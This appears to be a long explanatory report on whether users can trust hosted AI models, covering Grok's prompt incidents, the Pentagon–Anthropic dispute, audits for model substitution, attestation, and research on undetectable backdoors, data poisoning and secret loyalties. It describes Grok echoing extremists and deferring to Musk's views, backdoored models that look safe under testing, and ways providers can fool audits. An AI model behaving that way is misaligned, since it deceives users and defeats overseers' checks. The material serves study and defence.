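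In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line. It later apologised and mainly blamed an update to other code, which had been live for 16 hours and had restored old instructions. One of these told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said led it to echo extremist users. On this account, xAI's staff had the authority to make the update but did not intend the result, whereas in the May episode xAI said the person responsible was not authorised to make the change. However, making Grok blunter was company policy, and outsiders cannot measure how much the published line contributed.

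Grok 4 came out the following day. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison repeated the test and found no instruction to do this in the system prompt that Grok displayed. He guessed that the model had inferred that Musk owned its developer. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for those of xAI or Musk. The company then changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on independent analysis.

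This explanation is plausible, and it makes the case harder to deal with than one caused by a rogue employee. Stricter review of edits would not have prevented the behaviour, because there was no edit to review. Users who asked for the model's view of a war could get an answer shaped by Musk's views, much as if he had ordered it. xAI could remove the behaviour with another instruction only because someone had noticed the searches.

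### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In a legal case against Anthropic, the US Defence Department raised the fear that a developer could change its AI's behaviour, but did not allege that any change had taken place. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department cancelled a $200 million contract in early 2026 and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was illegally punishing it.

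In court, the department argued that Anthropic could "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during a military operation if the company felt, "in its discretion", that someone was crossing its red lines. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes the filing. The argument resembles Pettit's objection to the kindly master, because it depends only on Anthropic being able to interfere, whether or not it planned to.

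Anthropic answered in April with a 96-page filing to the federal appeals court in Washington. It said it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. It also said it could not see the model there or technically change it, and had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* put it. It added that the department could test each model before using it.

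Which side is right about the facts depends on where the model runs. If military staff used Claude through Anthropic's ordinary API, the company could do everything the department feared, and the suspension of Fable 5 later showed how fast it could shut a model off. A classified network, however, is cut off from the public internet. If the weights and the software that runs them are both on that network, and Anthropic's staff have no access to it, the company has no way to send commands. The department can check this by examining its own network, an option that customers of a hosted model don't have.

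A copy of Claude on a closed network keeps whatever Anthropic trained into it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals work without a connection. Claude could therefore decline a task during an operation without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The word "preemptively" in the department's filing covers this possibility, which remains even though Anthropic has no switch. The department can partly address it by giving the model thousands of realistic requests and seeing which it refuses, but would be much less likely to find a behaviour that appeared only in rare circumstances. It would also have to test each new version, and if it kept an old version to avoid the risk, it would fall behind.

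The contract clause, a right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, would have let the department sue if Anthropic interfered, but it would not have changed whether Anthropic was technically able to interfere. The isolation that protects the department from Anthropic also removes the benefits of central custody, because Anthropic cannot see misuse on the network or withdraw a dangerous model from it.

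The department had power over Anthropic too. Anthropic said the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI filed briefs in its support, although OpenAI had made its own deal with the military after Anthropic lost its contract. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, and the government then removed the labels the ruling covered. The Washington appeals court refused to suspend the department's action while it considered the case, and scheduled arguments for 19 May. These rulings meant Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but could not take part in new Pentagon contracts. In early June Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation, and the legal dispute was still unresolved on 11 June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

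### How the changes came to light

Outsiders learned of the changes at Anthropic and xAI by several routes, and hardly any of them would work for a careful secret change.

| Change | Who was responsible, on the company's account | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's weakened answers, June 2026 | Anthropic, as policy | Readers found a passage in the system card |
| The cap on AI research in version 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic, as policy | Anthropic disclosed it |
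| Grok's rule about sources, February 2025 | An employee without approval | Users got Grok to show its instructions |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Someone who evaded review | Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | xAI, by mistake | The posts were public and shocking |
| Grok's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | No one; the model did it without an instruction | Grok displayed its searches |

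The May instruction was clumsy because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had slanted Grok's answers only when someone asked about South Africa, many users would have blamed the training data. Grok also answers in public, where millions of people can compare its replies, whereas a hospital's or law firm's assistant works in private, and its users have no reason to ask strangers whether they got the same answer. Statistical tests can reveal some changes, but only if somebody already suspects a change and has earlier answers for comparison.

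Customers can act on a change only if they know about it. Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5's new filters required it to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flagged a violation. Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic suffered a backlash in June because it had described the hidden limits in print, and developers may conclude that it is safer to say nothing. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observed that a company could easily impose such limits without mentioning them, since the model would still appear to be helping. But any of the engineers who build such a limit may talk, and a leak would do more damage than disclosing it in a paragraph on page 13. This risk deters a company from adopting such a policy more than it deters a single employee,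 who has nobody else to keep quiet.

The known cases can't show how many changes stayed hidden. Ordinary users couldn't see five of the six changes in the table when they began. If half of all such changes are eventually discovered, about five more are still hidden, but if only one in twenty is, about 95 are. These cases give no reason to prefer either rate.

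## Outside audits: can users tell which model they are getting?

Customers who suspect that a service has swapped or altered a model can test it by sending it questions and analysing the answers. Such tests are good at catching resellers that always serve the wrong model. They are weaker when only some requests go to a different model, and they are little help in detecting swaps or changes made by the developer of a closed model, because nobody else has a copy to compare with.

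Model substitution means serving a different model from the one promised, usually for money. A service can charge for a large model, answer with a small one, and keep the difference. It can also save memory through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits and changes the answers slightly. Some substitutions are less deliberate. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a service may redirect requests because the requested model is overloaded.

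### Why one odd answer proves nothing

A language model normally picks each word fragment at random, using the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. Even with the randomness switched off, services running the same model can give different answers. Cai and colleagues switched it off for two open-weight models and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because of small numerical differences between computers and between the programs that run the models.

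Honest services differ in the temperature they set, how strongly they discourage repetition, and whether they add a system prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers and strings, which reveal small biases in a model's output. They compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found measurable differences in 14 of them.

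Users can't learn much about which model they are getting by asking it. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. A system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama often changed the name they gave. Test scores are too coarse to detect quantization. A quantized version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on a test of general knowledge, and the full version scored 78.17%.

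### How a statistical test works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing many answers at once with a two-sample test. The customer sends the same questions repeatedly to the suspect service and to a trusted reference, such as their own copy of an open-weight model. A program then measures how similar any two answers to a question are, by counting the positions at which both have the same word fragment, and combines three averages:

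distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the suspect answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If both groups of answers come from the same model, a trusted answer resembles a suspect answer about as much as it resembles another trusted one, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers share 12 fragments on average, two suspect answers share 14, and a trusted and a suspect answer share 10. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

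To check whether a distance of 6 is large, the program pools all the answers, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the customer concludes that the two services differ, because chance alone would rarely produce a distance that large.

Such a test has to be judged on both its false alarm rate and its power. The false alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest service, which the test just described sets at about 5%. Power is the probability that it flags a service that really is different. A low false alarm rate is not enough by itself, because a test that never flags any service has no false alarms but also no power.

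Gao and colleagues reached a median power of 77.4% against quantization and other changes, using 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one service. The services claimed that each endpoint ran one of four Llama models, but 11 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results can't show why an endpoint differed, because a programming mistake would look much like a deliberate change to save money.

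A service is harder to catch if it substitutes another model on only some requests. Suppose it does so at random on 10% of them. A customer who sends 20 requests has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of getting only genuine answers, in which case no test of those answers could detect the substitution. With 200 requests, that chance falls below one in a billion, but the customer still has to recognise about 20 substituted answers among 180 genuine ones.

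Suppose a test counts odd answers, and 5% of the genuine model's answers look odd, compared with 50% of the substitute's. Out of 200 answers, an honest service would produce 10 odd ones on average, and a dishonest service that uses the substitute for 10% of requests would produce 19. If the customer flags any service with 16 or more, the test will wrongly flag an honest service less than 5% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 80% of the time. With only 20 answers, the averages are 1 and 1.9, and a test with the same limit on false alarms would catch the dishonest service about one time in nine.

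If 10 out of 100 services were substituting models in this way, even the larger test would flag about four honest services along with about eight of those 10. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to test again or ask the service for an explanation, but a poor basis for a public accusation.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

The most striking evidence of substitution comes from resellers that offer well-known models without the developers' permission, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found these services through the code that researchers publish with their papers, starting with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used an unofficial reseller. The team then searched other public code for the resellers' web addresses, which led to 17 services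 and 187 papers. The operators of 15 services gave no clear information about their identity, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the study was finished.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. They used a fingerprint test called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models to find the closest match. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. The team also tried LLMmap on six endpoints it had set up itself, where it knew which model was running. The test wrongly flagged endpoints running the correct model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. A 3% false alarm rate would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints on average, so most of the 11 mismatches probably reflect real differences.

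It is less certain which models the resellers were running. One reseller charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Both the reseller's endpoint and Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than the real GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in the same mathematics competition. A model of that size should have done far worse. These endpoints may have been running a model missing from the library, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

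The worst drop in quality was on a medical exam, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The resellers were probably serving the real model, because all three endpoints passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The nearly identical scores suggest a common cause, but the study could not identify it. A clinic that relied on one of these resellers would have received bad answers even though the model was apparently the right one.

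Relying on resellers can also distort research. In one safety test, the official Gemini scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67, so a paper that tested a reseller's version would have made Gemini look safer than it was.

These findings apply only to unofficial resellers. The study used official APIs as its standard of comparison, so it did not test whether they serve the models they advertise. It also left out resellers that disclose where their models come from, such as Microsoft's Azure and the router OpenRouter. The 45.83% figure comes from three unofficial resellers that the team picked for their popularity and range of models, and it may not hold for the other 14.

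### Newer tests and their error rates

Several teams have since tried to build tests that still work despite honest differences in settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that changing the settings shifts all of a service's answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out from the rest.

Their test needs the weights of the model that the service claims to run. It scores each answer by how much less likely it is under that model than the model's own typical answers, measured in standard deviations. To adjust for temperature, it chooses the value at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the limit for this count by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and choosing a number that none of them would exceed more than 5% of the time.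 For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the test flagged a service if more than seven of its 200 answers scored above 3.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The false alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a service sent 10% of requests to another model, the audit's detection rate was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, with a median of 0.99. The older two-sample test caught none of the 10% substitutions when Mei and colleagues gave it the same 200 requests and the same range of honest settings.

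The new test failed only against the previous release of the same model. On short answers, its power against that release was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on the supplier. On long answers, it was 0.69 with one supplier and zero with the other. This gap is serious because an older release is also the substitute customers are least likely to notice themselves. The test also flags some honest services. One endpoint added its own system prompt, as its documentation explained, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

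*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires access to the official API but not to the model's weights. It asks for numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. Models tend to give the same answers about common facts, and a single model may answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. The audit uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering the same way, often wrongly, while other models answer differently. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, and the others gave the same answers 44–79% of the time. The audit counts how often the suspect service departs from the expected answers, and flags the service if the count is too high to be explained by the official model's normal inconsistency.

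Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 endpoints. They detected all 155 substitutions that a service would have an incentive to make, those where the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class. None of the 16 honest comparisons caused a false alarm. Those 16 results alone would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17%, but a later round added 28 more without an error. An audit cost 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, excluding preparation of the questions.

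They also audited 28 endpoints on six real relays and flagged seven, whereas a 5% false alarm rate would account for only one or two. Six of the seven sold Claude, and none of the six endpoints selling GPT-5.4 were flagged. On seven relays that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the cheaper version failed on five relays and the more expensive version failed on one. But Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy across their 24 endpoints. A high price evidently doesn't guarantee that users get the advertised model, but a discount on an expensive model is a good reason to test it.

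Coding assistants and other agents may call a tool without returning any text to analyse. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests which tools a model chooses. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and records the choice. A full audit repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times and costs less than a dollar. Among 36 open-weight models, the test distinguished all 630 possible pairs.

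Tool choices were also less sensitive to hidden system prompts. Wang and colleagues added three different prompts to each of five models and left the weights alone, so any alarm had to be false. Their tool-choice test raised one false alarm in 15 trials (7%), compared with ten (67%) for the two-sample test on text. A rank test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as comparing each answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model, raised eight (53%). A system prompt of a single space made the two-sample test reject three of the five models. Fifteen trials are few, but the gap is large. The problem is also common in practice, since 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the model's official format for requests.

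Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter, a router that discloses its suppliers, with OpenAI's own API and found no significant difference in any of them.

The tests differ most in how well they cope with partial substitution.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Performance when only some requests go to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues: surprising answers | The model's weights | Usually catches 10% substitution, but often misses an older release |
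| Fang and colleagues: obscure facts | The official API | Reaches 95% power at 15–34% for cheap substitutes and 22–55% for similar ones |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin: random numbers | A trusted source of the model | Catches 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85, for pairs of models that it separates well |
| Wang and colleagues: tool choices | The weights or the official API | Missed 50% in both pairs of models tried, and 60% in one of them |

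The percentages are not strictly comparable, since each team chose its own models and numbers of requests. But most of these tests are unlikely to detect a reseller that diverts one request in 20.

### Imitation, and models that only the developer has

All these tests compare behaviour, so a determined provider may try to imitate what the auditor expects. It might recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model, or train a cheaper model to give similar answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed the audit on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones.

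Auditors can therefore protect themselves by keeping some questions private and replacing them often. They can also make the questions look like ordinary requests, which is easier with obscure facts or email tools than with a demand for random digits. But a better imitation would pass more of the new questions too, so Zhang and colleagues treat a passed test as a lack of evidence of substitution, not as proof that the model is genuine.

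Different settings can cause the opposite mistake, in which an audit rejects the correct model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose among letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often they pick each. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For some models, even a minor change of settings led to a rejection, because the test checks only whether two services give the same distribution of answers. The customer may still have grounds for complaint, since the reseller is not delivering the official service, but changing the settings is a much milder charge than substituting another model.

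Closed models are harder to audit because only the developer and any partners that host the model have a reference copy. Auditors can check resellers by comparing them with the official API, which they assume is genuine, but this method fails when the official API is itself under suspicion. If OpenAI quietly served a smaller model under the name GPT-6 Astra, a reseller that forwarded requests to the official API would still match it.

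Gao and colleagues point out that customers can check whether a developer's API has changed by comparing its answers with ones they saved earlier. Their test detected extra training on as few as 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the training was on computer code and the test questions were not. Customers can't tell from this comparison whether the developer replaced the weights, changed a setting or installed new software, or whether the original model was the one the developer promised.

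Changes that affect only a few topics are harder to find. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A random sample of 200 requests would have had only about a 6% chance of including an affected one, so an auditor would have had to guess the topic first.

### Attestation: checking the machine instead of the answers

Secure hardware can let users check which model they are getting without guesswork. The enclave described earlier for routers can also hold the model. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the weights as well as the software, so the fingerprint in its attestation changes if anyone alters a single digit of either. The hardware signs the attestation with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

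Before sending a question, the customer's software checks that a real chip signed the attestation and that the attestation is fresh, so the service can't reuse an old one. It compares the fingerprint with the published value for the promised model. It also checks that the encryption key for the conversation belongs to that enclave. Otherwise, the service could show the customer a valid attestation from one machine and send the questions to another.

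If everything matches, imitation no longer helps the provider, because the customer isn't judging the answers. Partial substitution also fails, as long as every request goes through the checked connection. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust solution they examined.

The protection also slows the model only modestly, at least on a small scale. They ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at a time, the protected machine produced about 3% fewer word fragments per second, and the first fragment took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, output per second fell by about 15%. These figures may not hold for leading models, which run on many processors that constantly exchange data.

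The customer still has to trust the chip maker, because every other check depends on its key. The customer also has to trust the program in the enclave, so independent experts need to be able to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published fingerprint. If the system prompt and filters are outside the part that the hardware measures, the provider can change them without changing the attestation.

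Anyone can calculate the correct fingerprint for an open-weight model from the public files, but customers of a closed model have to get it from the developer. Attestation would then show that the closed model's weights match yesterday's, or those an outside auditor examined, without revealing them. This would rule out a silent replacement, but it would not reveal a flaw that had been there from the start, and the developer could still update the model just by publishing a new fingerprint.

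The main obstacle to attestation is adoption, because customers can't add it themselves. Nvidia has already built the necessary functions into its Hopper and Blackwell processors, and Apple has used attestation for its own AI service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. An iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple's main purpose is privacy, and users still have to trust Apple because it makes the phone, the chip and the server software. Customers of ordinary APIs have much less protection, since Liu and colleagues found that these services lack cryptographic guarantees. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges, according to Zhang and colleagues, but these are only the resellers' own claims.

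Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted chip. The provider would prove mathematically that it had run the promised model correctly, and the customer could check the proof without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still require a great deal of extra computation for large models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a more practical system of this kind, partly to deal with overbilling. Tests of the text cannot detect a service that runs the right model but overstates the number of tokens, because the answer is unaffected.

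A developer that won't offer either could still cooperate with an auditor in a more limited way. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before the service opens, the auditor examines each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries favour a secret set of words. Later, the auditor can count those words to check which model wrote a summary, without access to the provider's computers. But a provider could produce the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one, so the check doesn't verify the answer, which customers care about more than the summary.

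### Do models favour their own developers?

A service can pass every test of identity and still give biased answers. An attested, unaltered model might recommend its developer's products too often or judge the developer's mistakes too leniently. Measuring this bias requires a different comparison.

The simplest approach is to ask the model about its developer and the developer's rivals in the same words. An auditor might describe a lawsuit over a data leak, name OpenAI as the defendant in half the requests and Google in the other half, and have people who can't see the names rate how critical the answers are. Any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the name, since nothing else changed.

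Bias in product recommendations is harder to measure, because a developer's product may really be the best choice. Suppose Claude recommends Claude for a task in 60 of 100 requests, which proves little by itself. If models from OpenAI and Google recommend Claude for the same task in 35 of 100, the difference of 25 percentage points is a better estimate of the bias. It is still imperfect, because the rival models might be biased against Claude, and Claude may have more accurate information about its own abilities.

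In *DarkBench* (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for several kinds of manipulation, including favouring the developer's own products. They found this bias in some of the models and concluded that it was deliberate. The evidence that it was deliberate is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because a model may pick up a preference from the large amount of text about its developer in its training data. Testers can't distinguish that from an instruction to promote the company by looking only at the model's answers.

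A slant has the same effect on a user's purchase whether it comes from an instruction or from training. The cause matters for the remedy, because a developer can delete an instruction in minutes but may have to retrain a model to remove a trained preference. An auditor can use a few hundred requests to measure a slant that shows up in answers to ordinary questions. A preference that appears only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed, and finding one generally takes an audit for hidden objectives. Access to the weights or training data can help greatly with such an audit.

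## Experiments and proofs on behaviours hidden inside models

Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest developer can hide a behaviour in a model so well that no practical amount of questioning would reveal it. Other researchers have tested how much an attacker can do with poisoned training data alone, and how much auditors can find if they can examine the model's weights or training data.

### Why questioning can miss a backdoor

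Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests it on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret method of slightly altering any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to people the bank ought to turn down.

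The proof uses digital signatures, which software makers attach to updates to show that the updates are genuine. A signer uses a secret key to turn a message into a signature that is valid only for that message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't practically use that key to make one.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input to the classifier as a message followed by digits that might be its signature. The dishonest company adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier. The digits are almost never a valid signature, so the classifier gives its ordinary answer. When they are valid, the check replaces that answer with the one the company wants.

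A tester without the secret key would have to guess a valid signature. If one string of digits in 2¹²⁸ is valid, someone who had tried a billion strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding one. A cleverer search doesn't help, because any efficient method for finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one could also forge signatures. Even a tester who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one.

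The theorem therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, as much of internet security does. It also assumes that the company can build the classifier however it likes. It proves that such a backdoor is possible in any classifier, but gives no evidence about how often companies plant one.

An expert who could read the program might notice the signature check, which is not disguised, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore added a proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers simple networks with a single hidden layer of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, but chooses numbers that only look random. To tell such a network from one without a backdoor, a tester would have to solve mathematical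 problems that cryptographers consider too hard even for quantum computers.

Customers of a hosted model can query it but do nothing else to test it, so only the result about querying applies to them. Attestation would not reveal the backdoor either if it had been in the model from the start.

### Later proofs, and some remedies

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for testers who can see the weights applies only to weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody can write down the distribution of a trained model's weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the result to language models, but only if the developer also scrambles the finished program with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Unless honest developers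 scrambled their models too, the scrambling itself would look suspicious.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one of the 2022 backdoor constructions, though undetectable, gave the developer no special power. An outsider without the key could manipulate the network more effectively than the developer could with it.

Their own construction fixes this and works for networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the weights from those of an untampered network. The owner of the key can take any input and make a different one that the network treats as almost identical, which nobody else can do in a reasonable time. The construction requires that the first layer be random numbers that training never changes, and that later layers not stretch or shrink differences between inputs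 too much. Large language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them.

Other researchers have looked for defences that don't require finding the backdoor in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when someone uses it. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that it gives a wrong answer on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and changes at most a small fraction ε of all answers. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

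If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε × d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of functions can represent. A defender can therefore do well when triggers are rare (small ε) and the functions are simple (small d). With realistic computing time, defence is possible for any family that is easy to learn from examples, but under strong cryptographic assumptions, defence is impossible for programs in general. A large language model is much closer to a general program than to a simple function.

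A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and a user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which gives 97, and 45 − 60, which gives 85. The user then asks for 97 + 85, which gives 82, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 itself wrong.

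The method works because addition has a known structure, so the user can replace one question with several random ones. The proofs also cover other tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Nobody knows a comparable way to break a legal question into random questions and reassemble the answer, so the method is not yet useful for chatbots.

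### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The attacker in these proofs usually trains the model, but many more people can put text on the public internet, where developers collect much of their training data. Until recently, most studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every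 model size with 250, and the models still wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which at this scale would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 155,000 would take an organised campaign.

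The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their share of the training data because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. Adding more ordinary text teaches the model nothing about how to respond to the trigger, so it hardly counteracts the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success barely changed. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, larger training sets make poisoning easier because they draw on more sources that an attacker could reach.

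Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. When they continued training on clean text, one type of backdoor slowly weakened. An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents past the developer's filters, whereas the researchers added them directly to the training data.

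An attacker who can only poison data is also at a disadvantage compared with a dishonest developer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that poisoned examples can't install a backdoor with the protection that signatures gave in the 2022 theorem. If a model can learn from examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples can train a second model to recognise them too.

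Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem. The proof assumes the defender has the model's weights and labelled triggers, which are hard to get in practice. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, so it offers little reassurance against tampering by a developer's own staff.

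### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for bad behaviour and train the model out of it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor still worked. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted more often in larger models, although Hubinger's team had not planted them during the first, main phase of training.

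Later work on the same kind of model was more encouraging for defenders who have the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of linear probes, simple formulas that use a model's internal calculations to estimate whether it is about to misbehave. The probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Researchers could build a working probe from general pairs of examples that did not include the trigger.

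Such a score can still mean many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose one request in a million contains a trigger, and a probe catches 99% of triggered requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100 million requests, the probe would catch 99 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about a million harmless ones. The developer would need a quick second check to separate the two. The probes might also fail on another family of models, or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

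Detecting a backdoor's trigger does not necessarily reveal how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Patterns in the models' internal calculations separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but these patterns did not always control the response. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing other patterns, which carried the signal to later parts of the network.

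### Loyalty to someone the user doesn't know about

A typical backdoor links one trigger to one response, while a secret loyalty also makes the model serve a beneficiary without telling its users. The beneficiary might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that trained the model, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Grok's searches for Musk's views resemble a secret loyalty, but xAI says nobody built in that behaviour deliberately.

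Such loyalties vary in when they activate and in how much the model decides for itself. These hypothetical examples show the extremes.

| | One fixed action | Whatever action would help |
|---|---|---|
| Activates only on a narrow cue | A coding assistant adds a particular security flaw to software for one ministry | An assistant that receives a password starts working for a certain general |
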